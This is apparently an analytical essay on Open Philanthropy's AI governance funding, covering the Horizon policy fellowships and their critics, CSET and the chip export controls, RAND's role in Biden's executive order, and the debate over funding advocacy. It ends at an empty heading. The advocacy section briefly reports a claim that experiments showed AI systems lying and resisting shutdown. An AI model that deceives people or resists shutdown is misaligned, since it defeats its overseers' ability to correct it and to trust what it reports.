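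In the numerical example, with a verdict that is right 80% of the time and *r* at 0.6, waiting is worth 24 units and acting now is worth 20. Even a 4% chance that the new institutions do 100 units of harm would erase that 4-unit advantage.

The advantage of capacity is that it can change direction. A bad law stays in force until somebody repeals it, whereas an adviser can change their advice as soon as the evidence changes, and a funder can decline to renew a grant. Capacity also lets people respond to considerations that nobody has thought of yet. Anthony DiGiovanni, who doubts that anyone can weigh up the long-run effects of such work, argued in an online exchange that this ability doesn't help if a strategy's unintended effects may well outweigh its intended ones. But that objection applies at least as much to campaigning for a law, so it gives a funder no reason to prefer acting now.

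The risk also depends on who gets the money. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, accepted that capacity-building could do harm, but thought it would be very positive in expectation if thoughtful people who knew the field well did it. Bergal funds such work at the same organisation, which in 2023 surveyed 329 people working on catastrophic risks or likely to do so. Of these, 60% listed a programme or organisation that her team was funding among the top four influences on their careers. University groups came up most often, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20%.

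As Bergal warned, the sample was ad hoc, some respondents came through the organisations in question, and respondents knew who was asking. Still, the survey is reasonable evidence that money can change what people work on. It doesn't show whether their work did good, which is the harder part of the objection. Open Philanthropy's main protections were to choose people carefully and to stop funding them if they went wrong. Both rely on its judgement of what is going wrong, and sign uncertainty makes that judgement less reliable.

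### The Nunn-Lugar programme

Muehlhauser opened his post with a case in which foundation-funded experts were ready at the right moment. In 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart, with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and over a million people working at its nuclear facilities. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis 2013), a case study on Open Philanthropy's website, examined what American foundations had done about it.

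The foundations had started years earlier. In 1983 the Carnegie Corporation, a large foundation in New York, began a programme on avoiding nuclear war, which supported research and contacts between American and Soviet experts. The MacArthur Foundation made seven grants to Brookings between 1984 and 1989, the last worth $5 million. The researchers they supported included Ashton Carter at Harvard and William Perry at Stanford. Both came to know the senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, through Carnegie's meetings.

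Nunn worried about nuclear security without a foundation's prompting. In 1995 he recalled that when he visited American nuclear sites in Germany 20 years before, a guard slipped him a note asking him to come by the barracks. There he heard about drug use among the men guarding the weapons. In August 1991, days after a failed coup in Moscow, he asked Mikhail Gorbachev who had controlled the Soviet arsenal during the coup, and got evasive answers. That autumn he and Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, proposed using defence money to help secure Soviet weapons and provide humanitarian aid. Many in Congress objected to giving aid to the Soviet Union, and the two men withdrew the proposal.

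On 19 November, six days after the withdrawal, Carnegie's president brought Carter and Perry to meet Nunn and Lugar. Carter presented a new Harvard study of what could happen to the weapons if the Soviet Union broke up, then stayed behind with three Senate aides to draft a bill. Two days later he briefed 16 senators over breakfast. The Senate approved $500 million by 86 votes to 8 before the end of the month, and President Bush signed the law on 12 December, 23 days after Carter's first briefing. Nunn remembered the process taking longer, with six to eight weeks between rejection and passage.

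The programme started slowly, partly because the Bush administration was unenthusiastic about it and the Pentagon had to take the money from other programmes. By 2013 it had helped eliminate more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles. Critics included the Cato Institute, whose *Nunn-Lugar Act* calls the law a wasteful and dangerous illusion in its full title.

Soskis was cautious about crediting the foundations. The same Senate accepted a proposal similar to the failed one after hearing from Carter, but his evidence may not have made the difference, because by then Nunn also had a Republican partner and a Soviet deputy minister had come to Washington to ask senators for help. Soskis thought that Nunn might have got a similar bill through without the Harvard study, though almost certainly not as fast, and any delay was dangerous while the Soviet Union was collapsing. Muehlhauser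 left the earlier attempt out of the main text of his post, though a footnote quotes a passage about the senators already working on a similar scheme.

The story supports much of what Open Philanthropy was doing. The foundations paid for people, research and personal connections for most of a decade before there was a bill to draft. One official who had worked on the Harvard project said that Carter did not go to the meeting to pitch any particular programme.

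But Carter's study did recommend that the American government help secure the Soviet weapons. Senators disagreed about spending money on an old enemy, but it was clear without further research that keeping nuclear warheads away from terrorists would be good. So a specific proposal could follow within hours of the first briefing, and a law within weeks. Muehlhauser had no equivalent recommendation for AI in 2020. He added that he was not suggesting that AI resembles loose nuclear weapons or that AI arms control should be an urgent priority.

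The foundations' support also had an effect after the law passed, because some of the experts went into government. Under President Clinton, Perry became Secretary of Defense and Carter became an assistant secretary responsible for the programme.

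## 2021: fellowships that placed people in government, and the objections to them

In 2021 Open Philanthropy set up a fellowship to get people who knew about AI or biotechnology into policy jobs much faster than Carter and Perry had got theirs. It expected most fellows to have no policy experience. That July, Muehlhauser (2021) explained in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* why he wanted more people in such jobs. He wrote for readers who already knew about effective altruism and longtermism, and he warned that the views were his own and not necessarily Open Philanthropy's.

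### Three bottlenecks

Open Philanthropy had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good AI governance grants to spend as fast as it wanted, which Muehlhauser blamed on three bottlenecks.

One was a lack of suitable people. He estimated that only a few thousand people would call themselves primarily longtermist. There were about 6,500 active effective altruists, and 40% of those who answered a survey had put the long-term future first, which gives 2,600 people. The United States, by comparison, had about 700,000 registered Libertarian voters. Fewer still of these longtermists had the skills for governance work, so the vast majority of the governance grants had supported people who, as far as he knew, were not longtermists and may never have heard of the idea.

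Open Philanthropy also did not know which intermediate goals were worth reaching. If it had, it could have paid any competent person to pursue them, whatever that person thought about the far future.

The third bottleneck was that research that might provide this clarity was hard to delegate to outsiders, because people approach a question differently depending on which outcomes they care about. For example, an economist who studies AI regulation for a ministry might measure its effects on prices and jobs and never consider catastrophes. Muehlhauser also worried that, in a minority of cases, the research could spread dangerous information.

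These problems make each other worse. Outsiders can't pursue the right goals until somebody identifies them, and too few people might be able to do that. Recruiting and training more people was an obvious place for a donor to start.

Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field, and he reported "very little consensus" on which would do more good than harm. They disagreed even on whether faster or slower progress in AI makes an existential catastrophe less likely. He suspected they agreed less than they had a few years earlier, perhaps partly because there were more of them. Consensus seemed to him easier to reach in biosecurity.

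A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who had helped governments with long-term decisions, was surprised to hear that finding useful goals was so hard. Planners in other fields list possible goals, write scenarios and run tabletop exercises, but the commenter had seen very little of this from longtermists, and people at several AI governance groups had said that nobody was doing it. The commenter had found useful goals fairly easily. One was that people with influence over AI should be equipped to make good decisions in a crisis, which led to specific policies such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI.

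Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of this work in private, but that it usually convinced only those already sympathetic to its conclusions. He said there was no consensus even on whether to make government generally smarter about AI, though some doubters thought this would be unimportant rather than harmful.

The commenter was right to want more of the work in public, since outsiders can't find mistakes in an analysis they haven't seen. But the commenter's main example, the goal of equipping officials well, is close to capacity building. Those officials would still have to answer the hard question of whether to slow AI down.

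### Credibility ahead of an "AI crunch time"

Muehlhauser advised longtermists to choose jobs partly for what they would learn and how much influence they might have later. One promising option was to build credibility, "both deserved and perceived", over many years of dedicated service. Once it was clearer which policies were good, these people could help get governments and companies to adopt them. In the meantime they would learn what officials can and can't do, which would help them work out which policies to recommend.

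He suggested that they prepare for an "AI crunch time", a period of one to 20 years in which people might make the decisions that most affect how transformative AI turns out. He guessed that if this period came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to 15 years. He expected many of these decisions to be made by technology and national-security officials in the United States, China and a few other places, and by technology companies with access to huge amounts of computing power. He thought a few chip companies might matter too. He offered no argument for these guesses.

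The range of dates matters a lot to whether the advice could work. Someone who started a fellowship in summer 2022 would have had less than three years in Washington by the start of 2025, enough to become a useful committee aide but rarely enough to run anything. By 2040 the same person could run an agency.

It is also much easier to tell whether people are seen as credible than whether they deserve to be. A job title is evidence that an employer trusts someone, but that person's judgement about transformative AI may not really be tested until the crisis comes. Muehlhauser's remedy was for people to keep studying the problem while they worked. He thought that anyone who wanted to research AI strategy should usually spend time in government or at a leading AI lab first. He recommended Open Philanthropy's new fellowship to readers considering work in American policy.

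### From scholarships to the Horizon Institute

Open Philanthropy had awarded scholarships for this sort of career since 2020. It said its earlier funding rounds in AI policy had covered a wider range of activities than the fellowship would, but had not included the professional development it now planned to add. It also paid for other institutions' programmes. *Georgetown University — Policy Fellowship (2021)* records $246,564 for a fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy, and Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown another $239,061 for it in 2022.

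*Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* (2021) announced a programme to grow the community of people working where American policy overlaps with Open Philanthropy's longtermist work, especially on AI and biosecurity. Fellows could work in federal agencies, congressional offices or think tanks. The organisers hoped that some would stay in policy, and thought that those who left for technology companies or effective altruist organisations would still benefit from knowing how Washington works.

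Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the project, traced the idea to his time at CSET in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He was on CSET's founding team and helped recruit staff. He met many people who understood AI very well but had never worked in policy, which made them risky to hire. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them some AI. He found few programmes to train technical people in policy work, so he set out to create one. He had never run a nonprofit and had no legal entity to receive grants, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate the project.

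The first class had 15 fellows, most of whom began their placements in 2022. Open Philanthropy put the cost at $2,869,940, including grants to some of the hosts and running the programme. That is about $191,000 per fellow, and the total was less than 3% of what Open Philanthropy gave CSET between 2019 and 2021. Some fellows went to institutions that Open Philanthropy already supported, including Aurelia Attal-Juncqua, who joined the Center for Health Security, and Di Cooke, who joined CSIS.

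Open Philanthropy invited applications for a second class in 2022, again under its own name. Zwetsloot's team then became an independent nonprofit with launch grants from Open Philanthropy. The new organisation, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, took over the fellowship. *Technology Policy Fellowship* now carries a notice that Open Philanthropy no longer runs the programme and offers funding for career changes instead.

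### How a placement works

Applicants in 2021 submitted a CV, a personal statement and a short essay on one specific policy that the American government should adopt. They also had to explain how their plans fitted Open Philanthropy's goals. Open Philanthropy did not know which policies to ask for, but the essay was a sensible way to see how applicants thought. The organisers gave more weight to communication and temperament than to knowledge, because it was much easier to teach someone how congressional committees work than to change their personality. Horizon's selection process has since added interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test.

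Successful applicants then train for two or three months. Under the original plan, people heading to agencies and think tanks would study remotely for eight weeks, at about seven hours a week, and spend a weekend in Washington, so that they could keep their jobs. People heading to Congress trained full time for three weeks with a partner organisation. The training covers how government works, who influences policy, and how to write a memo that a busy official will read.

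After that, the fellows look for a host. In the first round, those on the agency and think-tank tracks had two months, and anyone who didn't find one had to leave the programme. Horizon coaches fellows for interviews and introduces them to hiring managers, but the host decides whether to take them. Open Philanthropy expected no shortage of offers. TechCongress, a similar programme, had received seven offers for each fellow in 2020, and in 2019 about 100 congressional offices wanted one of the 30 fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. These numbers reflect demand for expertise, but also for staff whose salaries someone else pays.

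Horizon pays the salary, and the host supervises and directs the work. In the first class, Open Philanthropy paid some fellows directly through a scholarship grant and others through a think tank or partner organisation. By late 2023 most Horizon fellows earned a base salary of $105,000 and junior fellows earned $70,000. Zwetsloot wanted the pay to be high enough that people could afford to apply, but not so high that it attracted people who would refuse an ordinary government salary afterwards. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists salaries of $130,000 and $78,000 for the 2027 class, and at least $190,000 for a new senior category. First terms last six months for junior fellows and a year for the others, and fellows can apply to renew.

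Some fellows spend their two terms in different places. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World* describes a graduate who studied biological threats and planned to start at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, before moving to the executive branch.

An outside organisation can't normally pay the staff of a government office. In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter, Lazzaro (2023) identified the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the law that lets nonprofits do so, both in federal agencies and on Capitol Hill. The Act mainly covers agencies, which can use it to borrow people from universities, nonprofits and state governments. The House and Senate also have their own ethics rules for fellows paid by outside organisations.

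### How many fellows stay

All 15 members of the first class found a host, according to Open Philanthropy. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an undated recommendation to donors, counted more than 50 placements and reported that every fellow who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. By July 2026, Horizon reported more than 100 fellows and alumni, and said that over 90% of alumni had moved into full-time policy and government roles.

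These numbers are excellent for a programme meant to start careers, but nearly all come from the people who run or recommend it. Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows, who felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. Founders Pledge still thought it was too early to judge the effect on their careers with confidence. Because applicants already want to work in policy and Horizon picks those most likely to do well, comparing fellows with applicants who only just missed a place would better test how much the fellowship adds.

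The retention figures also don't measure the quality of the fellows' advice. Zwetsloot's example of a success was a fellow who helped run the health department's programme of free COVID tests and masks, in a new office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff. He expected many of the other benefits to be "more nebulous and long-term", because they would come from having enough informed people around when policymakers had questions about technology.

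### What Politico reported

In October 2023 a Politico investigation found, by Lazzaro's account, that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer was leading the Senate's inquiry into how to regulate AI, and his three main allies on the subject, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Richard Blumenthal, who sat on the Judiciary Committee as senators drew up plans for AI licensing, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

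Many of Politico's sources called this a conflict of interest, because a funder with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic paid the fellows' salaries while Congress was deciding how to regulate such companies. Critics also feared that the fellows' network would get Congress to focus on long-term dangers and delay rules that would immediately restrict technology companies.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, connected the two complaints. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a conservative magazine article that drew on Politico's reporting, describes her argument that only some companies could cope with a licensing system. Licensing would therefore protect the few large, well-funded firms in Open Philanthropy's network from competition, so a law that looks strict could still suit the companies it covers. Her argument is about the law's effects, though, and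 a person could support licensing out of fear of a catastrophe without wanting to help any company.

Lazzaro described the influence as covert, which is only partly fair. Open Philanthropy had advertised the fellowship publicly and listed the first 15 fellows and their hosts on its website. But a voter who called a senator's office would have had little reason to suspect that a private foundation was paying someone who worked there.

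The fellowships cost little by Washington's standards. Lazzaro noted that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 24 times the cost of that year's class of fellows. But the fellows worked inside the offices where lobbyists have to request meetings. Open Philanthropy said the congressional placements included drafting legislation and preparing for hearings.

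Politico had shown that the fellows had access to the right offices at an important time, but what they did with that access is much harder to establish. A senator who already cares about AI is more likely to want a fellow who understands it, so the fellows' presence in the offices that led on AI could as easily be a result of the senators' interest as a cause of it.

The same difficulty affects later coverage. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* looked for signs of influence on export controls, which many effective altruists support. Horizon's profiles described one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee who had supported export controls, and another who had researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that runs them. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted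 a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

The profiles show that fellows worked on export controls, a policy that people in the funder's circle liked, but not that the policy would have been different without the fellows. Export controls had plenty of other supporters. While Banks was hosting the fellow, his office and the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote letters together about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China.

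Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, objected to the arrangement itself. He said the AI industry was putting its staff into Congress, where they might write the laws on AI, and called this "a conflict of interest." Horizon is a nonprofit whose first funder was a foundation, so calling its fellows the industry's staff is an exaggeration. His objection is stronger if it rests on the principle that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest, because then nobody has to prove that a particular fellow did wrong.

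### How Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, answered that the two organisations were separate. According to The New American, he said that Horizon's founders had worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up their own organisation and pay the fellows directly. He denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows.

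Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the relationship had been "really hands-off" from the beginning and that he had run the project independently. Horizon took no policy positions and taught none to its fellows, who decided with their hosts what to work on. Their work included checking AI tools for fairness and studying technology infrastructure in Africa, neither of which has much to do with existential risk. He also denied that a former employee of an AI company would necessarily favour it, saying that some had become quite critical because of what they saw there.

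Horizon had a written policy of working independently of its donors, and it would refuse money from anyone who seemed to want to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes. Zwetsloot had always planned for Open Philanthropy to be one of several funders, and by late 2023 the others included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation.

Horizon later told the Washington Examiner that it did not screen applicants for ideological alignment, and that its fellows and donors held a wide range of political views. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Someone close to Horizon told the paper that fellows disagreed about export controls and effective altruism, and some had published essays against apocalyptic views of AI or against burdensome regulation.

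### Can a programme be neutral if its funder is not?

None of this coverage produced evidence that Open Philanthropy or Horizon told a fellow what to recommend. But a funder can affect policy without giving instructions by helping to decide who gets the job.

Open Philanthropy's views helped decide who was selected in the first round. The 2021 announcement listed three main criteria besides seniority, and the first was "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". The others were aptitude for policy work and some knowledge of technology. Levine's denial is therefore hard to accept without qualification for that round. Even if Zwetsloot's team read every application without interference, it applied a test based on the funder's priorities. Horizon's statement that it does not screen for ideology can still be true of its later selection. The Horizon fellows in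 office when Politico published would have come from the first two classes, which were both recruited under Open Philanthropy's name.

How much such a test biases policy depends on what longtermists agree about, and Muehlhauser's account is good evidence that in 2021 they agreed on very little. If veterans of the field could not agree on whether AI development should speed up or slow down, then choosing fellows who shared their concern would not have determined how those fellows would advise a senator on licensing. The fellows would probably have agreed, however, that catastrophic risks deserved more attention, which was what the critics objected to. An aide who thinks a pandemic or an uncontrolled AI system is the greatest danger will bring different papers to a meeting from one who worries about biased hiring software, even if neither has a bill to promote.

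Horizon's rule against donors who want specific policy outcomes does not address this. Open Philanthropy could pass that test in 2021 more easily than most political donors because it was unsure whether particular policies would help or harm. But Muehlhauser wanted credible people in government to be able to act once they knew what would help, and he noted that the same careers might give them "hiring authority", which would let them bring in other thoughtful longtermists. A funder that reasons this way does not need to influence current policy, and may come to want particular outcomes after its fellows have taken permanent jobs.

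If the fellows have no effect on what their hosts do, Open Philanthropy wasted its money, but if they do have an effect, voters can reasonably ask who chose them and why. Horizon's best answer is that elected members and senior officials remain in charge and can ignore any advice they dislike. That is true, but Zwetsloot defends the programme by arguing that government lacks independent expertise, and an office that can't judge technical advice for itself will find it hard to notice when the advice is slanted.

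The balance between Republican and Democratic offices suggests that the programme doesn't favour either party, but it is weak evidence of balance on AI, because disagreements about AI often occur within both parties. The essays by sceptical fellows are better evidence, because fellows would be unlikely to write them if the programme enforced its funder's opinions. Nobody has published a survey of fellows' views before and after the fellowship, which would show whether training or the company of other fellows changes those views.

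Older fellowships, including those of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for people to work in government, in much the same way. Open Philanthropy's fellowship differed mainly in choosing people partly for their concern about a small set of risks. Most people would object to an oil company paying for an aide on an energy committee, even if the aide were honest and the committee assigned all the work. A foundation usually has less to gain financially, but it can care just as much about the result.

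More funders would help, as long as the public can see who they are. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Examiner. That is more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both manage accounts for donors who recommend where the money goes, and the filings don't identify those donors. Horizon may well keep all of them from influencing its work, but outsiders can't check whether its funding has become more varied.

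Barring fellows from working on anything that interests their funder would remove the conflict but would also stop an AI expert from advising on AI, which is the reason an office wants one. Publishing each fellow's host, subject and source of pay would interfere much less with that work. Zwetsloot himself did not regard fellowships as a long-term solution. He thought they were too small to meet the need and that government should have this expertise permanently on its own staff.

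## 2022 to 2026: what happened once there were policies to ask for

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. CSET's Saif Khan had argued for controls on the machines 21 months earlier, so researchers paid by Open Philanthropy had worked out a major policy before anyone at Open Philanthropy had publicly asked for one. *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023), published in April 2023, seems to be the first public list of policy ideas from Open Philanthropy's staff, and Muehlhauser deliberately left the chip controls off it.

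### The chip controls

The administration had revealed part of the policy on 1 September, when it stopped American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* describes the full version as a landmark in US-China relations. Ambrose (2022) reported in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* that companies had to suspend some of their work in China immediately unless they got exemptions.

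This only partly matched Khan's plan. He had wanted the United States to act together with Japan and the Netherlands, and to keep selling China chips for peaceful commercial uses. The administration moved first and persuaded other countries afterwards, and it restricted the chips as well as the machines.

CSET clearly took part in the debate. Besides sending its data to the Commerce Department, it publicised in 2022 its finding that the Chinese military depended on American technology, and on factories in Taiwan and South Korea, for its AI chips. Emily Weinstein, a CSET research fellow, proposed a new export control regime to the congressional commission on China. Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, had moved to the White House. But we can't tell from this who wrote the rule or what persuaded them. Helen Toner later said that CSET had been influential, and she was in a position to know,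 but she was talking about her own employer.

Without CSET, the United States would probably still have restricted chip exports in some form. Ambrose names Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, as an architect of the controls, and officials were already so interested in competition with China in 2019 that CSET chose its early topics to suit them. CSET is more likely to have affected the details. An official who wants to keep chipmaking tools from China has to know which tools matter, who else sells them and how soon China could make its own, because a mistake about any of these could make the controls useless.

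Even if CSET made a difference, Open Philanthropy had no settled view on whether that difference was good. Muehlhauser, who had led the governance grants for years by then, saw "both pros and cons" in the controls and neither recommended nor opposed them. He thought one advantage was that the limits on machines would help keep chip production in a single supply chain, where governments could later apply safety rules.

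### What Muehlhauser asked for

His 12 ideas fall into five rough groups:

- licences for developing "frontier" models (the most capable general-purpose ones) and for assembling large clusters of advanced chips, with a system for tracking the chips;
- export controls on frontier models, strict security at the companies that build them, and public money for research on defending computers;
- security features on chips that would let governments check how people use them, and a way to shut down a large cluster or training run quickly;
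- safety tests that include an independent auditor, reports of AI incidents, and public money for particular kinds of safety research;
- clearer liability for harm, and an antitrust exemption so that developers can cooperate on safety.

Some of these were quite specific. He suggested that export controls might apply to any model trained with as much computing power as $1 billion could buy in 2023. Companies would report incidents much as airlines do, and the regulator could keep many of the reports confidential. He also wanted large clusters to have an emergency power switch that was not connected to any network. As far as he knew, most data centres lacked one.

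He wrote that the opinions were his own, not those of Open Philanthropy or of the AI company Anthropic, on whose board he sat without pay or shares. He said that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny or was ready to implement, that any of them might do more harm than good, and that the post shouldn't convince anyone. But he included a form for readers who wanted to help develop the ideas or campaign for them, so he evidently thought some were good enough to start on.

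Muehlhauser said little about why he had changed his mind since 2021. He wrote that "much has changed", mentioned recent advances in AI, and said many people had been asking him for policy ideas. A day after publishing, he added that ambitious regulation was justified when half of the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The survey result is a good reason to want some regulation, but it doesn't show which rules would help, and a badly designed rule could make a catastrophe more likely.

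He had also reached tentative answers to the two questions he had used in 2020 to illustrate uncertainty about whether a policy would help or harm. He now thought certain regulations would probably reduce catastrophic risk, and he had become more wary of speeding up AI. In early 2022 he had weakly favoured subsidies for American chip factories and public funding for AI research, but by April 2023 he weakly expected both to do harm, partly because they might bring transformative AI sooner. He added that more analysis "could flip me back". A funder that had spent heavily on the subsidies in 2022 would have regretted it a year later, which is the kind of mistake he had been trying to avoid.

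The licences are a big change from 2016, when Karnofsky was willing to fund analysts who might do nothing but argue against government intervention. But Muehlhauser still thought slowing AI immediately was less important than being able to slow it during the most dangerous period, which he expected to come later. Tracking chips and licensing developers would give governments that ability, whereas a law against training models on copyrighted text, for example, might slow AI in 2023 but be of little use afterwards.

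### RAND and Biden's executive order

Biden signed a broad executive order on AI at the end of October 2023. Among other things, it required developers to report the results of certain safety tests to the government. Politico reported that RAND, by then under Matheny, had been heavily involved in drafting the order, according to DailyAI's summary of the investigation, *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023).

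The evidence of RAND's involvement is stronger for Biden's executive order than for the chip controls, because RAND admitted that it took part. In September 2024 Matheny received a hostile letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. According to the letter, he had acknowledged days before Biden signed the order that RAND helped with the drafting. A RAND spokesperson later described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions, and RAND said Matheny himself had no part in writing the order. The letter disputes that RAND's help was so limited and accuses it of an "outsized role", especially in the section on safety. How much of the final text RAND influenced remains in dispute.

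Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a gift of $10.5 million in the month Biden signed the order. Matheny could spend both this and an earlier gift of $5.5 million as he chose. According to Open Philanthropy, he put the new money into a training programme in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China and a fund for research that policymakers need. Open Philanthropy gave a further $2.5 million, bringing the total to $18.5 million. *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* justifies that gift partly by Matheny's record at CSET and in the White House.

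The October gift came too late to pay for much of the drafting. RAND had been advising the American government for decades, so the White House might well have asked for its help anyway. The earlier gift may have let RAND put more people on AI, or people who worried more about catastrophes, but the grant descriptions don't connect any of the money with the order. Matheny's own influence is even harder to credit to Open Philanthropy. The CSET grant gave him an institution to run for two years, but he had already directed IARPA and would have been a plausible choice for the White House without it.

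Donald Trump repealed the order after he returned to office. The complaint in the Senate Commerce Committee letter had been that the order would impose "woke" safety standards and protect powerful, established AI companies. Deborah Raji had made a similar point about licensing when Politico reported on the fellowships, so critics with very different politics suspected that safety rules would suit the largest companies.

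Critics also objected to how some of Biden's advisers got their jobs. Ben Buchanan, who joined the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all the ethics rules, that he answered only to Biden and his senior staff, and that Trump had hired AI experts in the same way. That is a good defence of the appointment, but an adviser who answers only to the president can still bring ideas from a previous job.

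### Whether the money should have gone to advocacy

Open Philanthropy's staff spent almost no time campaigning for particular policies themselves, and in late 2024 most of their AI money was still going to research and to training people. In May 2025, *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* argued that the whole field should put advocacy ahead of research. The post came from the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group that had drafted its own AI safety bill. Its writer estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. He thought the main problem was that a company that releases a dangerous model early keeps the profits while other people suffer most of the harm. Changing that incentive, he argued, takes a law, and more research can only describe it in more detail.

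The writer mentioned Muehlhauser by name and said that even Muehlhauser's tentative support for policies was out of date. Radical uncertainty, the writer argued, made sense when a field was new. For instance, it would have been premature for Gregor Mendel to recommend conservation laws, because nobody yet understood what made species different. But by 2025 researchers knew why training could give an AI system goals that nobody intended, and experiments had shown systems lying and resisting shutdown. The writer thought anyone who still doubted that safety rules were good should at least name a specific drawback that might outweigh the benefits.

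His case rests on an expected-value calculation. If a life is worth $1 million, then a law with a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths is worth

0.001 × 1,000,000,000 × $1,000,000 = $1 trillion.

By comparison, he put the cost of his group's policies at about $60 million a year for the government and $1 billion a year for the industry. But his calculation leaves out any chance that the law makes things worse. If the law also had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe of that size, perhaps by moving AI development to a country with lower standards, the expected harm would cancel out the expected benefit and leave only the costs. So even if the stakes are enormous, he can refute Muehlhauser's argument only by showing that the law is much more likely to prevent a disaster than to cause one.

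The writer doubted that companies would leave the United States to escape regulation, since they already put up with very high rents and taxes to stay in places like Silicon Valley. He quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had dismissed threats to leave as "just theater". A commenter replied that investment could move even if the companies didn't, and that American cloud companies might offer Chinese frontier models if training their own became too hard. The writer thought some loss of American influence would be worth accepting to avoid a large risk of catastrophe.

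There is a better argument for advocacy in Open Philanthropy's own reasoning. In the invented example used earlier, waiting for experts who were right 80% of the time often beat acting on a policy that was only 60% likely to be good. Now suppose the funder is already 80% sure that the policy is good. Acting now is worth

(0.8 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 60 units.

If the funder waits, the probability that the policy is good and the experts approve it is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the probability that it is bad and they approve it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Waiting is worth at most 64 − 4 = 60 units, and less if the advice might arrive too late. A funder therefore gains nothing by waiting if it is as confident in the policy as its experts are reliable.

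Muehlhauser never put a probability on any of his 12 ideas, so we don't know whether he was close to 80% sure of any of them. Others who studied the question were still unsure of most proposals. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh found that some policies look great at first but fail when you trace their effects through a particular scenario. He called near-term AI policy confusing, apart from two recommendations. This supports campaigning for a few policies while research continues on the rest.

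The best argument against the call for advocacy is that advocacy can turn one party against the whole subject. A commenter on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* argued that this had already happened. In the commenter's account, advocates took technocratic proposals to the Biden administration because it was in power, and when it began to adopt some of them, Republicans turned against a subject that had been fairly neutral. The writer largely agreed about the executive order. He thought the order would have reduced catastrophic risk only slightly and had made later laws harder to pass. He proposed backing only bills with sponsors from both parties. He also expected Republican opposition to soften, because the Republican staffers he had met were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks.

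This reply helps Open Philanthropy less than it first appears to. RAND is a research institution, yet its advice was blamed for the executive order. Open Philanthropy had mostly avoided advocacy, but its grantee still became a target once officials acted on RAND's advice.

Open Philanthropy knew it had trouble reaching conservatives. Most people working in AI governance were left of centre, and Open Philanthropy's staff had spent years looking for groups that could reach the right. They said they had found few that were good enough, and that money was not the constraint. But Good Ventures did not consider itself a suitable funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, so other donors had to pay for those.

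*An Activist View of AI Governance*, which introduces the same series of posts, blames the neglect of advocacy partly on funders' habit of hiring academic researchers. That may be true, but American law also limits how much a charity can lobby, and the AI safety groups that could lobby freely were tiny. In 2025 the largest of them spent $310,000 on federal lobbying, while the AI industry spent over $100 million.

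Political money changed quickly after that. Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes AI regulation, had started with more than $100 million from investors and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. But in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in October that the committee had received no new donations in the previous quarter, and that committees favouring AI safety had become a major force in the midterm elections. This suggests that advocates could find money and willing voters once they tried. It is much weaker evidence about what they could have done in 2021, when few voters had used a capable AI system.

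### Open Philanthropy's account of its early years

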